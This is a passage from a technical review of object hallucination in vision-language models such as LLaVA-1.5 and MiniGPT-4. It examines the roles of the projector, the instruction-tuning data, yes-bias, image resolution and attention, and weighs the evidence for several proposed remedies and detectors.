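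Gröger and colleagues also tried the C-Abstractor, a projector that mixes information between patches and reduces 576 tokens to 144. With caption training, it averaged 43.0, slightly better than the MLP's 41.6. Keeping every patch was evidently not essential for these benchmarks, though the C-Abstractor has 19 times as many weights as the MLP and still produces more than four times as many tokens as MiniGPT-4's Q-Former.

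### How much hallucination comes from the projector

The projector appears to account for only a small share of LLaVA-1.5's hallucinations in yes-or-no answers. If a precise mapping learned from captions were important, starting instruction tuning with a random projector should have produced many more errors, but it produced almost no extra ones. Instruction tuning still trained all of these projectors, however, so this result is stronger evidence about the caption stage than about the finished projector. Khayatan and colleagues' retraining of the language model alone is better evidence about the finished projector, because the improvement had to come from information that the projector already passed on.

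The projector could matter more for small or unusual objects, where the bird test showed a loss of detail, and in long descriptions, since later mentions often concern minor parts of a scene. POPE would not detect much of this effect because its questions are mostly about common objects. A direct test would be to train versions of LLaVA-1.5 with different projectors on the same data and compare the false objects in descriptions of equal length.

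For MiniGPT-4, the Q-Former could cause more of the errors, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for the model's poor POPE results. BLIP-2 also passes 32 vectors to a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, and its adversarial F1 is 80.9, compared with MiniGPT-4's 71.4 in Li and colleagues' test. The prompts may have differed, but a model can clearly do much better than MiniGPT-4 with the same number of visual tokens. BLIP-2 still scores about three points below LLaVA-1.5, and some of that difference could come from compressing the image into 32 vectors.

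## The effect of instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a vision-language model on example responses to requests about images. Some of the examples used for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 mention objects that are not in the image, and others mention objects too small or hidden for the vision encoder to detect. The original LLaVA's training data also had few examples with "no" as the answer. There is strong evidence that a lack of "no" answers biases models toward answering "yes". Several retraining experiments support the claim that faulty or over-detailed examples cause models to describe objects that are not there, but the evidence for this is less complete.

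### How absent objects get into the training data

A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's 158,000 instruction examples without access to the images. For each COCO image, Liu and colleagues gave it the human captions and a list of labelled objects with bounding-box coordinates. In their example, five captions describe people loading luggage into a vehicle in an underground garage, and the boxes include a person, a backpack and a suitcase. From these captions and boxes, GPT-4 wrote as if it were looking at the images, producing 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning examples.

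This data can include objects that aren't in the image if GPT-4 adds a plausible detail or repeats a mistake in COCO's labels. Training then raises the probability of every token in the answer, whether or not the image supports it. If a description mentions a clock that isn't there, the model learns to write "clock" for a picture without one. LLaVA-1.5 was also trained on this data.

MiniGPT-4 generated the drafts of its own instruction-tuning examples. After the first of its two training stages, Zhu and colleagues had it describe 5,000 images from Conceptual Captions, with the instruction "Say everything you see." If a description was 80 tokens or shorter, they prompted the model to continue. This probably led it to mention more objects that weren't in the images, since MiniGPT-4 hallucinates more towards the end of long descriptions.

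ChatGPT then removed repeated sentences and stray characters and completed unfinished sentences. It received only the text, so it could not check the objects against the image. Finally, Zhu and colleagues checked the descriptions by hand and kept about 3,500. They say they verified each one was correct, but the faults they list are stock apologies and redundant wording, not invented objects. Training on the finished data did make the model more fluent. Before this second stage, 35 of 100 detailed descriptions failed because of problems such as repetition and broken sentences, compared with 2 afterwards.

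In *HalluciDoctor*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated how often both datasets mention objects that are not in the image. They used an object detector to add to the existing labels, then counted the sentences that named an object missing from the combined labels. These made up 28.1 per cent of sentences in LLaVA's data and 22.6 per cent in MiniGPT-4's.

In *HallE-Control*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023) disagree with Yu and colleagues about the source of the problem. They found that GPT-4 added no absent objects to LLaVA's descriptions, and they blame COCO labels that are correct but refer to things people can hardly see, such as people behind a train window or a person with only the knees visible. The two groups may be describing some of the same cases, because Yu and colleagues would count a person behind glass as absent if their detector missed that person.

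### Cleaning the data and retraining MiniGPT-4

Yu and colleagues also tested whether cleaner data leads to fewer hallucinations. In their method, ChatGPT turns each detail of a training description into a question, and BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 answer it from the image. For example, if the description mentions a clock in the background, ChatGPT asks what is in the background. An automatic score from 0 to 1 measures how well each answer agrees with the description. If the average score is below 0.5, ChatGPT deletes the detail.

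Cleaning LLaVA's data cut the share of sentences that mention objects not in the image from 28.1 to 8.3 per cent. Yu and colleagues then trained MiniGPT-4-7B on different versions of this data, starting each time from the model produced by the first training stage. The last version adds edited images, with objects pasted into scenes where they rarely occur. The researchers measured object hallucination in the model's descriptions of 500 images outside LLaVA's data.

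| Training data for MiniGPT-4-7B | False object mentions (%) | Sentences with a false object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's data | 12.0 | 35.0 |
| LLaVA's data, cleaned | 5.9 | 19.6 |
| LLaVA's data, cleaned, plus edited images | 5.7 | 16.6 |

Cleaning the data halved the share of false mentions, which is good evidence that the content of the examples matters. This result doesn't settle the disagreement with Zhai and colleagues, because the method deletes any object the three models fail to confirm, whether it is absent or just hard to see.

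Training on LLaVA's data increases hallucination less than the paper's opening figure suggests. The figure shows a rise from 9.23 per cent in the original MiniGPT-4 to 21.73 per cent after this training. But 21.73 is the average of six scores, three for object mentions and three for whole sentences, while 9.23 matches the original model's score for object mentions alone. On comparable scores, hallucination rose from about 9 to 12 per cent of object mentions and from about 24 to between 32 and 35 per cent of sentences.

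Cleaning MiniGPT-4's own 3,500 descriptions had less effect. The share of false mentions fell from 9.2 to 8.4 per cent, and the share of sentences containing one fell from 23.7 to 18.6 per cent. Much of MiniGPT-4's hallucination therefore seems to have other causes, although 13.3 per cent of the sentences in the cleaned data still named an absent object.

### Yes-bias as a gap in the training data

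The LLaVA-1.5 developers attribute the original LLaVA's tendency to answer "yes" to a lack of yes-or-no questions in its training data. GPT-4 wrote the conversations in that data from lists of what each image contained, so its questions probably concerned objects that were there, and a model that always agreed would rarely have been wrong.

An idealised classifier shows how strong the effect can be. Let π be the share of yes-or-no questions in training whose answer is "yes". By Bayes' rule, the classifier's odds are

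$$\log\frac{p(\text{yes}\mid\text{image})}{p(\text{no}\mid\text{image})} = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \log\frac{p(\text{image}\mid\text{object present})}{p(\text{image}\mid\text{object absent})}$$

When π is 0.5, the first term is zero and the answer depends only on the image. If π rises to 0.95, the evidence from the image must favour absence by more than 19 to 1 for "no" to be the more likely answer. A real model doesn't follow the formula exactly, but training it on questions that mostly have the same answer should still bias it toward that answer.

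Zhai and colleagues' results on POPE's adversarial questions suggest that the kind of training data matters more than the amount. They compared 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA with Shikra, a model of the same size and structure that was trained on a mixture of datasets, including short-answer questions.

| Model and instruction data | Yes-rate (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 80,000 GPT-4 examples | 86.9 | 68.6 |
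| LLaVA, 158,000 GPT-4 examples | 84.6 | 69.1 |
| LLaVA, 2.4 million GPT-4 examples (SVIT) | 89.0 | 65.0 |
| Shikra, mixed datasets | 46.6 | 82.3 |

Training LLaVA on thirty times as much GPT-4 data made its bias toward answering "yes" slightly worse, while Shikra showed no sign of this bias. Shikra also skipped the caption-training stage, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

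### What changed between LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5

LLaVA-1.5's instruction data includes 83,000 examples from VQA-v2, a set of short questions about images. VQA-v2 pairs similar images that need different answers to the same question, so a model cannot do well by always answering "yes". These examples also include an instruction to answer in a single word or phrase.

Liu and colleagues added this instruction because InstructBLIP's short-answer examples did not make clear how long an answer should be. With it, LLaVA-1.5 could learn to give one-word answers to some requests and long descriptions to others. This may explain why its POPE scores improved so much more than its descriptions. POPE's questions resemble the VQA-v2 examples, whereas a request for a detailed description resembles the examples GPT-4 wrote without seeing the image.

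The two changes brought LLaVA's largest gains on MME, which fits the idea that they reduced yes-bias. MME asks two questions about each image, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". A subtask is worth up to 200 points, half for correct answers and half for images where both answers are correct, so always answering "yes" earns 50. Zhai and colleagues measured 48.3 for the original LLaVA-7B on counting, 50.0 on position and 55.0 on colour. The model scored 150 on the existence of objects, so it did not always answer "yes".

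Still, the developers' results don't show how much of the improvement on POPE came from the new questions. The developers report no POPE scores for the intermediate steps between LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5, and the two models also differ in image resolution, projector and language model. InstructBLIP was also trained on VQA-v2, yet Zhai and colleagues found that its 7-billion-parameter version answered "yes" to 73 per cent of the adversarial questions, which is a reason for caution about crediting the new questions. However, InstructBLIP's language model was frozen during training, unlike LLaVA-1.5's, so the same questions may have had less effect on its answers.

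The amount of data was probably not decisive for LLaVA-1.5 either. When Liu and colleagues trained it on a random half of the 665,000 examples, its POPE performance did not fall, and cutting the data to 30 per cent made little difference.

### Adding questions about absent objects

A more direct test of the explanation is to add the missing "no" answers. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, built LRV-Instruction, a set of 400,000 examples that includes misleading requests. (This is a different group from the one that developed LLaVA.)

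They too had GPT-4 write from text alone, mostly using Visual Genome, a dataset with about 21 described and located regions per image. Along with ordinary requests for 16 kinds of task, GPT-4 wrote three kinds of misleading ones:

- requests about objects, activities or attributes that are not in the image, such as a zebra where the picture has an elephant;
- requests that give a real object the wrong attributes, such as the wrong colour of clothing;
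- requests with false background knowledge, such as a wrong name or event.

When a request contains a false premise, the answer corrects it. Liu, Lin and colleagues limited answers to 30 words because they suspected that long answers in earlier datasets had introduced details not in the images. Ten annotators checked 500 examples and judged 91 per cent of the requests appropriate and 85 per cent of the answers acceptable, so even this dataset contains a fair number of errors.

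Liu, Lin and colleagues also varied the mix of ordinary and misleading requests in the training data and scored the models' yes-or-no answers. Accuracy on misleading requests was below 10 per cent with no misleading examples, between 50 and 60 per cent with two ordinary examples for every misleading one, and above 80 per cent with an equal mix. The equal mix still gave 92 per cent accuracy on ordinary requests, but training on only misleading examples reduced that to 10 per cent. This is the best evidence that the balance of examples causes yes-bias, since only the mix changed. *Prescribing the Right Remedy* (2024) likewise credits the dataset's negative examples with teaching models to answer "No" to misleading requests.

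For MiniGPT-4-7B, they replaced the usual second stage with training on LRV-Instruction, again changing only the linear layer. They report these results on MME:

| MiniGPT-4-7B | Perception score | Correct when the answer is "yes" (%) | Correct when the answer is "no" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 616 | 53 | 54 |
| Trained on LRV-Instruction | 896 | 58 | 68 |

Accuracy rose on both kinds of question, so the model did more than switch to answering "no". The original model's accuracy was close to chance on both, which suggests this version of MiniGPT-4 had little bias toward answering "yes" to correct on MME. The improvement may come as much from practice with short questions, which its usual training data lacked, as from the misleading examples. The paper's POPE results are for another model, mPLUG-Owl, so they don't show how much MiniGPT-4 would improve on that test.

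Training on LRV-Instruction did not make MiniGPT-4's descriptions more accurate. In Yu and colleagues' test, 10.0 per cent of object mentions were false after this training, compared with about 9 per cent for the original model. Training a model to reject false premises evidently does little to stop it from describing objects that are not in the image.

### Correct examples that the model cannot see well enough

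In the LLaVA-1.5 paper, Liu and colleagues propose that training examples may cause hallucination even when every object they describe is in the image. They suggest that the model learns to hallucinate if the descriptions contain many details too fine for it to make out at its image resolution.

Suppose that 100 training images show a table, and that 30 of them also contain a cup too small for the vision encoder to register. The descriptions of those 30 images correctly mention the cup. Because the model cannot distinguish them from the other 70, the best it can do in training is to give "cup" a probability of about 30 per cent whenever an image shows a table. It learns how often cups appear with tables instead of how to recognise cups, and will sometimes describe a cup where there is none.

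Liu and colleagues base the idea on a version of LLaVA-1.5 with higher-resolution input, LLaVA-1.5-HD. At 448 by 448 pixels, they say, hallucination in detailed descriptions fell significantly, but they give no score for descriptions. Their POPE scores hardly changed:

| Model | F1, random | F1, popular | F1, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 87.1 | 86.2 | 84.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B-HD | 87.5 | 86.4 | 85.0 |

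With 3,000 questions, differences of half a point or less could easily be due to chance. They don't refute the idea, because it concerns fine details in descriptions, while POPE tests recognition of whole objects and its labels contain many errors. But the paper that makes the claim includes no measurement of it.

LLaVA-1.5-HD also differs from LLaVA-1.5 in more than resolution. It uses the 224-pixel version of CLIP, divides the image into tiles, encodes each tile separately and adds a small copy of the whole image. Even if resolution were the only difference, sharper images could reduce hallucination either by preventing the model from learning to guess during training or by helping it identify what is in the image at test time.

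### HallE-Control's tests of resolution and data

Zhai and colleagues tested the same idea by scoring image descriptions. The two papers share an author, Chunyuan Li, so they are not fully independent. The test, CCEval, uses 100 Visual Genome images. GPT-4 extracts the objects from each description and compares them with the image's annotations, which cover far more kinds of object than COCO's 80 categories. Most descriptions are about 100 words long, which makes the scores easier to compare.

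The first table is for a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA that uses LLaMA 2 as its language model. Coverage is the share of annotated objects that the description mentions.

| Image resolution | CHAIR<sub>S</sub> (%) | CHAIR<sub>I</sub> (%) | Coverage (%) | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 79 | 21.7 | 32.0 | 110 |
| 224 pixels | 74 | 19.3 | 32.8 | 113 |
| 336 pixels | 64 | 16.0 | 33.4 | 109 |

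Hallucination fell with each increase in resolution, without a loss of coverage or a large change in length. Zhai and colleagues made the 112-pixel version by shrinking the images and then enlarging them to 224 pixels, so the first two rows use the same encoder and number of visual tokens. These rows are the cleanest comparison, but a difference of five descriptions in 100 could be chance. The larger step to 336 pixels also changes the encoder and more than doubles the number of patches.

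The gain was smaller on LLaVA-1.5-13B. Encoding the image in several windows to preserve more detail reduced CHAIR<sub>I</sub> from 17.8 to 15.5 per cent and CHAIR<sub>S</sub> from 66 to 64 per cent. A similar test on LLaVA-7B is unreliable because all five figures in its 224-pixel row match those for the 13-billion-parameter model at 112 pixels. One of the two rows is probably a copying error.

The amount of instruction data has no consistent effect on hallucination, although Zhai and colleagues conclude that more data increases it. CHAIR<sub>I</sub> for LLaVA-7B rose from 19.7 per cent with 80,000 examples to 25.3 per cent with 158,000. But it was 23.3 per cent with the 2.4 million examples of SVIT, even though those descriptions averaged 297 words. The size of the language model mattered little for LLaVA, whose CHAIR<sub>S</sub> was 82 per cent with both 7 billion and 33 billion parameters.

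A model can hallucinate objects in its descriptions without having a yes-bias. Shikra had no yes-bias on POPE, but its CHAIR<sub>I</sub> on CCEval was 24.4 per cent, almost as high as that of LLaVA-7B trained on the full 158,000 examples.

### Marking the objects a detector cannot find

To test the effect of hard-to-see objects without changing the resolution, Zhai and colleagues ran an image-tagging model called RAM on LLaVA's training images. They used the COCO objects that RAM missed as a rough guide to what LLaVA's encoder would miss. They put brackets around those objects in LLaVA's 23,000 detailed descriptions and trained LLaVA-7B on the result. The model then put brackets around some of the objects in its own descriptions.

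The last column of the table multiplies the number of objects by the share that were false.

| LLaVA-7B | Objects per description | False objects (%) | False objects per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 9.31 | 25.3 | 2.36 |
| Bracketed training, objects outside brackets | 7.63 | 17.1 | 1.30 |
| Bracketed training, objects inside brackets | 1.66 | 63.9 | 1.06 |

Objects inside brackets were almost four times as likely to be false as those outside. The model had therefore learned to distinguish objects it detected in the image from objects it inferred, which supports the hypothesis. But the number of false objects stayed the same, at about 2.4 per description. Zhai and colleagues report a 44 per cent reduction in hallucination, from 25.3 to 14.0 per cent, because they don't count false objects in brackets as hallucinations but still include all bracketed objects in the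 total number of objects.

HallE-Control, the method that gives the paper its name, tries to reduce the guessing itself. It adds one trained matrix W just before the layer that turns the language model's final vector e into word scores, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged:

$$e' = e + \varepsilon W e$$

The matrix trains with ε set to −1 on 10,000 new descriptions that GPT-4 wrote using only the objects RAM had found, and with ε set to +1 on the 23,000 original descriptions. After training, the user can set ε to any value in between.

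LLaVA-7B was trained to do this without brackets. Its CHAIR<sub>I</sub> was 26.6 per cent at +1 and 20.9 per cent at −1, compared with 25.3 per cent for the standard model. Coverage stayed about the same, and the descriptions at −1 were longer than usual, so shorter descriptions cannot explain the fall. This moderately supports the hypothesis, since removing hard-to-see objects from the examples reduced hallucination at the same resolution. CHAIR<sub>I</sub> for the 13-billion-parameter version fell from 16.0 to 6.4 per cent, but that version was trained with brackets, which again exclude some guesses from the count.

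### Hiding objects in images the model trained on

Li, Zhou and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2026), tested whether models rely on the image even for pictures from their training data. Their benchmark, POPEv2, has 500 images from COCO's training set and a copy of each with one object covered by a black patch. For both versions, the model must say whether that object is in the image. In one example, a woman and a girl sit in front of a laptop. When the laptop was covered, LLaVA-1.5 still answered that there was a laptop and that the two were looking at it.

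LLaVA-1.5-7B confirmed 95.4 per cent of the visible objects and 51.0 per cent of the covered ones. LLaVA-1.5-13B confirmed 94.4 and 49.0 per cent, respectively. Li, Zhou and colleagues did not test MiniGPT-4.

They call this a training bias and say that models hallucinate more on images they have seen in training. The POPEv2 scores alone don't establish that, because all the images come from the training set. The rest of the scene also strongly suggests a covered laptop, so the model may be inferring it without remembering the particular photograph. Khayatan and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B confirmed 45 per cent of likely but absent objects in unedited pictures, which is not much lower.

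Li, Zhou and colleagues then looked for the part of the model responsible. They trained linear probes on the internal vectors for normal images and tested them on images with covered objects. The probes were right at least 94.9 per cent of the time, even in the last layer of the language model, but the model's own choice between "Yes" and "No" was right only 80.8 per cent of the time. They concluded that the bias lies mainly in the language-modelling head, the final matrix that converts the last vector into a score for every token.

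The gap shows that the model has information it doesn't use, but it cannot place the fault in the head alone. If h is the last vector and w<sub>yes</sub> and w<sub>no</sub> are the head's weights for the two answers, the model says "yes" when

$$(w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}})\cdot h > 0$$

A probe applies the same kind of formula, but with weights fitted to the correct answers. If the probe succeeds where the head fails, h contains the information along a direction that the head does not use. The head could be using the wrong direction, or the earlier layers could have failed to move the information to the direction it uses. The probes also had an easier task, because they learned to recognise specific kinds of object, while the head has to use the same "yes" and "no" weights for every question.

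Their remedy, Obliviate, retrains only the head, about 2 per cent of the model's parameters. LLaVA-1.5 first describes images from its own training data again, and CHAIR-style word matching finds the false objects. A program cuts out the phrase around each one, such as "there is a chair". Training then minimises

$$-\sum \log p(\text{reference answer}) \;+\; \alpha \sum \log p(\text{phrase with a false object})$$

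The first sum keeps the model close to good answers, the second makes the false phrases less probable, and α sets the balance between them. For LLaVA-1.5, Li, Zhou and colleagues used 12,000 hallucinated descriptions and 36,000 reasoning examples.

The POPEv2 rates for visible objects after retraining can be calculated from the F1 score and the rate for covered objects. Object HalBench tests written descriptions and is similar to CHAIR.

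| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible objects confirmed, POPEv2 | 95 | 82 |
| Covered objects confirmed, POPEv2 | 51 | 16 |
| Descriptions with a false object, Object HalBench | 46.7 | 34.7 |
| Object mentions that are false, Object HalBench | 25.1 | 18.3 |

The model became more likely to say "no", but it also became better at telling the two kinds of image apart. The gap between its yes-rates for the two kinds grew from 44 to 66 points. Since only the head changed, the last vector must already have contained the information needed for the better answers. The training used no yes-or-no questions about covered objects, so making false phrases less likely in descriptions also changed how the model answered direct questions.

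The benefit on the original POPE is doubtful. Li, Zhou and colleagues report that adversarial F1 rose from 77.6 to 84.5, but the LLaVA-1.5 developers measured 84.2 for the unmodified model. The improvement in descriptions is more convincing because it grew steadily with the number of hallucinated descriptions used in training. The share of descriptions containing a false object fell from 40.7 per cent with 1,000 of these training descriptions to 34.7 per cent with 12,000.

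## What happens inside the language model

When LLaVA-1.5 names an object, researchers can measure how much of each attention head's attention falls on the image and translate the model's intermediate vectors into words. Both LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 attend less to the image, on average, when they name hallucinated objects than when they name real ones. But hallucinated objects also tend to appear later in a description, where attention to the image is lower for every word. Among first mentions of objects at the same position in a description, the difference in average attention largely disappears, although the pattern across individual heads still helps to identify hallucinations.

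### Measuring attention and reading intermediate vectors

The most detailed study of attention in both models is by Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, which appeared at the CVPR conference in 2025. A head's attention weights over all the tokens it can draw on add up to 1. The visual attention ratio (VAR) is the part that falls on the n visual tokens:

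$$\mathrm{VAR}^{(\ell,h)}(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} A^{(\ell,h)}(y,i)$$

Here A is the weight that head h in layer ℓ gives to visual token i when the model produces the word y. If the ratio is 0.12, the head gives the other 0.88 of its weight to the prompt and the description so far. The ratio measures where a head draws information from, but not what that information is or whether it changes the answer.

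The second tool is the logit lens. It takes the language-modelling head, the matrix W that turns the model's last vector into word scores, and applies it to a vector from an earlier layer:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W v_i^{\ell})$$

For a visual token over a suitcase, the most probable word might be "suit" or "lug". If the word is unrelated, the token's vector may still contain information about the suitcase in a form that W cannot decode.

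### Hallucinated objects get less attention on average

Jiang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 2,000 COCO images in detail with greedy decoding. Using COCO's labels, they classed 4,397 object tokens as real and 1,842 as hallucinated. If an object's name had several tokens, they used only the first.

For real objects, attention to the image was consistently high in layers 5 to 26 (numbered from 0 to 31). This range seems to have two stages. In layers 5 to 18, the logit lens mostly returned words unrelated to the image patches, while in layers 19 to 26 the words matched the patches. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model first gathers visual information and then interprets it, though they acknowledge that the choice of boundaries is somewhat subjective. Bendre and colleagues' probes could tell present objects from absent ones from layer 8 onwards, so the information may be usable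 before layer 19.

Real and hallucinated objects differed most clearly in layers 5 to 18. To measure the difference, Jiang and colleagues averaged the ratio over the H heads in each layer and added up the layers:

$$\mathrm{SVAR}_{5\text{–}18}(y) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{\ell=5}^{18}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{VAR}^{(\ell,h)}(y)$$

MiniGPT-4-7B showed a similar pattern in layers 3 to 14 when the analysis was repeated with 2,999 real and 981 hallucinated tokens. The last two columns show each sum divided by the number of layers.

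| Model | SVAR, real | SVAR, hallucinated | Attention on the image, real (%) | Attention on the image, hallucinated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.70 | 1.25 | 12.1 | 8.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.50 | 1.06 | 10.7 | 7.6 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 2.25 | 1.67 | 18.8 | 13.9 |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, but a significance test cannot rule out a third factor that affects both attention and hallucination.

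SVAR detected hallucinated objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B with an AUROC of about 0.74, meaning it ranked a hallucinated object as riskier than a real one about 74% of the time. A small neural network trained on the ratio for each head in layers 5 to 18 reached 0.90. But a network trained on only the first five layers also reached 0.90, and one trained on only the last five reached 0.84, so the signal is not confined to the middle layers.

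Jiang and colleagues also looked at what individual attention heads attended to. In one picture, the heads focused on the bus when the model wrote "bus", but on several objects when it hallucinated "people". They suggest that mixing information from several objects produces the false one. Their evidence is a set of example pictures, without a count of how often this happens.

### Changing the attention

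To test whether attention affects hallucination, Jiang and colleagues increased it while the model was writing. Before the softmax that turns attention scores S into weights, they raised the score of each visual token i:

$$S^{(\ell,h)}(i) \leftarrow S^{(\ell,h)}(i) + \alpha\,\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h'=1}^{H}\bigl|S^{(\ell,h')}(i)\bigr|$$

The number α sets the strength of the increase. Patches with large scores across many heads get the largest increase. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 COCO images with α = 0.5. F1 is calculated for the objects named in the descriptions.

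| Layers changed | CHAIR<sub>S</sub> (%) | CHAIR<sub>I</sub> (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 15.6 | 76.7 |
| 0–4 | 31.0 | 10.4 | 77.1 |
| 5–18 | 25.0 | 6.7 | 76.1 |
| 19–26 | 53.4 | 14.3 | 77.5 |
| 27–31 | 53.4 | 15.7 | 77.2 |

This is an intervention, so it shows that attention in the first 19 layers affects which objects the model describes. It does not show that too little attention caused the original mistakes, because the change could also work by making the model mention fewer objects. Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) retested the method in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* and found that precision rose from 75.8 to 86.6 per cent but recall fell from 78.1 to 69.2 per cent, so F1 barely changed.

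The effect also depends heavily on the strength, α. Raising α from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered CHAIR<sub>S</sub> from 41.6 to 1.0 per cent, but F1 fell to 49.3. MiniGPT-4 was less sensitive, perhaps because it has only 32 visual tokens. Its CHAIR<sub>S</sub> fell from 31.8 to about 22 per cent at an α of 0.5, and its F1 was still 67.4 at 0.7.

Stronger attention to the image can also make the text repetitive. In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) compared LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of 500 images with and without an attention intervention. On average, the longest repeated passage grew from 3.2 to 7.0 tokens and the number of different tokens fell from 53.8 to 49.5, although the descriptions got slightly longer. In the worst examples, the model kept repeating "rice pilaf" or a phrase about street signs. Repeating a real object lowers CHAIR<sub>I</sub> without removing any hallucinated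 ones.

### Distance between the image and the text

Xing and colleagues suggest a reason why some parts of the image might get too little attention. A head calculates an attention score by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token. Vicuna uses rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of numbers in these vectors by an angle that grows with the token's position. For a query at position i and a key at position j, the score before the softmax is

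$$\frac{q_i^{\top} R_{j-i}\, k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where d is the length of the vectors and the rotation R depends only on the distance between the two tokens. One of the pairs in each of Vicuna's heads rotates by 0.01 radians per position. If the query and key have the same values in that pair, its contribution is proportional to cos(0.01 × distance), which is 0.995 at a distance of 10 and 0.07 at 150. The contribution later becomes negative and then rises again. But the pairs rotate at different speeds, so at long distances they increasingly cancel out. This makes links between distant tokens weaker on average, though training can teach particular heads to compensate.

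LLaVA-1.5 receives the image patches row by row from the top left, followed by the user's request, so the top-left patch is 575 positions further from the request than the bottom-right one. Xing and colleagues measured attention from the request to the image in LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that it weakened towards the top left when they applied rotary encoding. They measured only the first layer, so their result is weak evidence about the layers where most of the visual processing seems to happen.

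Their stronger evidence comes from changing the order of the visual tokens. They trained one model with the usual order and one with the order reversed, with a shortened second stage of training for both. They then cut 3,000 labelled objects out of COCO images, pasted each at 144 positions on a grey background and asked the models whether the object was there.

| Position of the object | Usual order (% found) | Reversed order (% found) |
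|---|---|---|
| Top-left corner | 34 | 41 |
| Bottom-right corner | 38 | 36 |
| Best position | 52 (tenth of 12 rows) | 50 (third row) |

Each model did worst in the corner furthest from the request. Reversing the order also moved the best position from the lower part of the picture to the upper part. Since the order was the only intended difference between the models, this is good evidence that it affects recognition. Distance is not the only factor, because the usual model also did badly in the bottom-right corner, right next to the request. Every object was in the picture, so the wrong answers were missed objects rather than hallucinations.

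### Concentric Causal Attention

Xing and colleagues' remedy, Concentric Causal Attention, numbers the visual tokens in square rings from the edge of the image to the centre. All the tokens in a ring share one position, so LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens take up 12 positions. The method also changes which visual tokens have access to which others, so that those near the centre can use information from the rings around them. Xing and colleagues then retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B with its usual data.

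They report large gains on POPE, but they took their baseline from an earlier paper. Zohrabi and colleagues measured a much higher accuracy for the unmodified model:

| POPE images | Baseline used by Xing and colleagues (% correct) | Concentric Causal Attention (% correct) | Unmodified LLaVA-1.5, Zohrabi and colleagues (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 81.4 | 86.9 | 86.8 |
| A-OKVQA | 79.1 | 87.0 | 86.2 |
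| GQA | 79.0 | 85.7 | 84.8 |

Gains of 5 to 8 points shrink to less than one when measured against the higher baseline. The LLaVA-1.5 developers also reported a higher baseline, with an average F1 of 85.9 on COCO images, compared with 85.5 for Concentric Causal Attention. The method may improve LLaVA-1.5's POPE score slightly, but most of the published gain comes from a weak baseline.

It also made a small difference to full-length descriptions. Under greedy decoding, CHAIR<sub>S</sub> fell from 46.2 to 43.0 per cent and CHAIR<sub>I</sub> from 12.9 to 11.5 per cent, with almost the same recall and length. With beam search, CHAIR<sub>S</sub> fell by only 0.8 points. With only 500 images, changes this small could be due to chance. So token order affects how well the model finds objects, but there is little evidence that it causes many of LLaVA-1.5's hallucinations.

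### Controlling for position and repetition

Distance could still matter within a description, because each new word is further from the image than the last. The model also divides the same total attention among more text as the description grows. Both effects would reduce attention to the image for later words, whether or not the objects they name are real.

Zohrabi and colleagues tested whether this explains Jiang and colleagues' result. They analysed LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of 5,000 COCO images, averaging attention over layers 5 to 18 and over the 20 image patches with the most attention. They also found more attention for real objects than for hallucinated ones overall. But when they compared objects at the same position in the text, the hallucinated ones usually had at least as much attention.

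This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the combined data disappears or reverses within each group. Suppose the attention values were as follows:

| Position | Real objects | Hallucinated objects |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Late | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Hallucinated objects have more attention than real ones in both rows. But if 80 per cent of real objects come early and 80 per cent of hallucinated ones come late, the overall average is higher for real objects (0.108) than for hallucinated ones (0.082).

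Repetition is a second confounder. The model attends more to the image when it first mentions an object than when it repeats one, and it repeats real objects more often than hallucinated ones. At any given position, hallucinated objects are therefore more likely to be first mentions, which raises their average attention. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared. Low average attention in these layers is a poor sign of hallucination after controlling for position and repetition.

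### What individual heads still reveal

Averaging can hide differences between heads, so Zohrabi and colleagues also built a detector, HaloProbe, that uses each head separately. Nearly all of its main network's 4,102 inputs describe the strength and spread of attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 heads, both when the model writes the object's name and at the next step. The rest cover word probabilities, position and repetition.

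A network trained on ordinary descriptions could simply learn that late objects are risky. To prevent this, Zohrabi and colleagues balanced the training data so that position and repetition gave no clue to the answer. A second, much smaller network estimates how often objects are real given only their position and repetition. If the first network's estimate is f and the second's is g, HaloProbe combines them as

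$$p(\text{real}) = \frac{f g}{f g + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

For an early object with f = 0.3 and g = 0.9, the result is 0.79. The attention pattern looks suspicious, but early objects are usually real.

HaloProbe's AUROC was 0.935 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.936 on MiniGPT-4. The next table shows the results on LLaVA-1.5-7B when Zohrabi and colleagues replaced some of the inputs with random noise.

| Inputs replaced with noise | AUROC |
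|---|---|
| None | 0.935 |
| Attention | 0.828 |
| Attention and word probabilities | 0.817 |
| Position, repetition and first mention | 0.921 |

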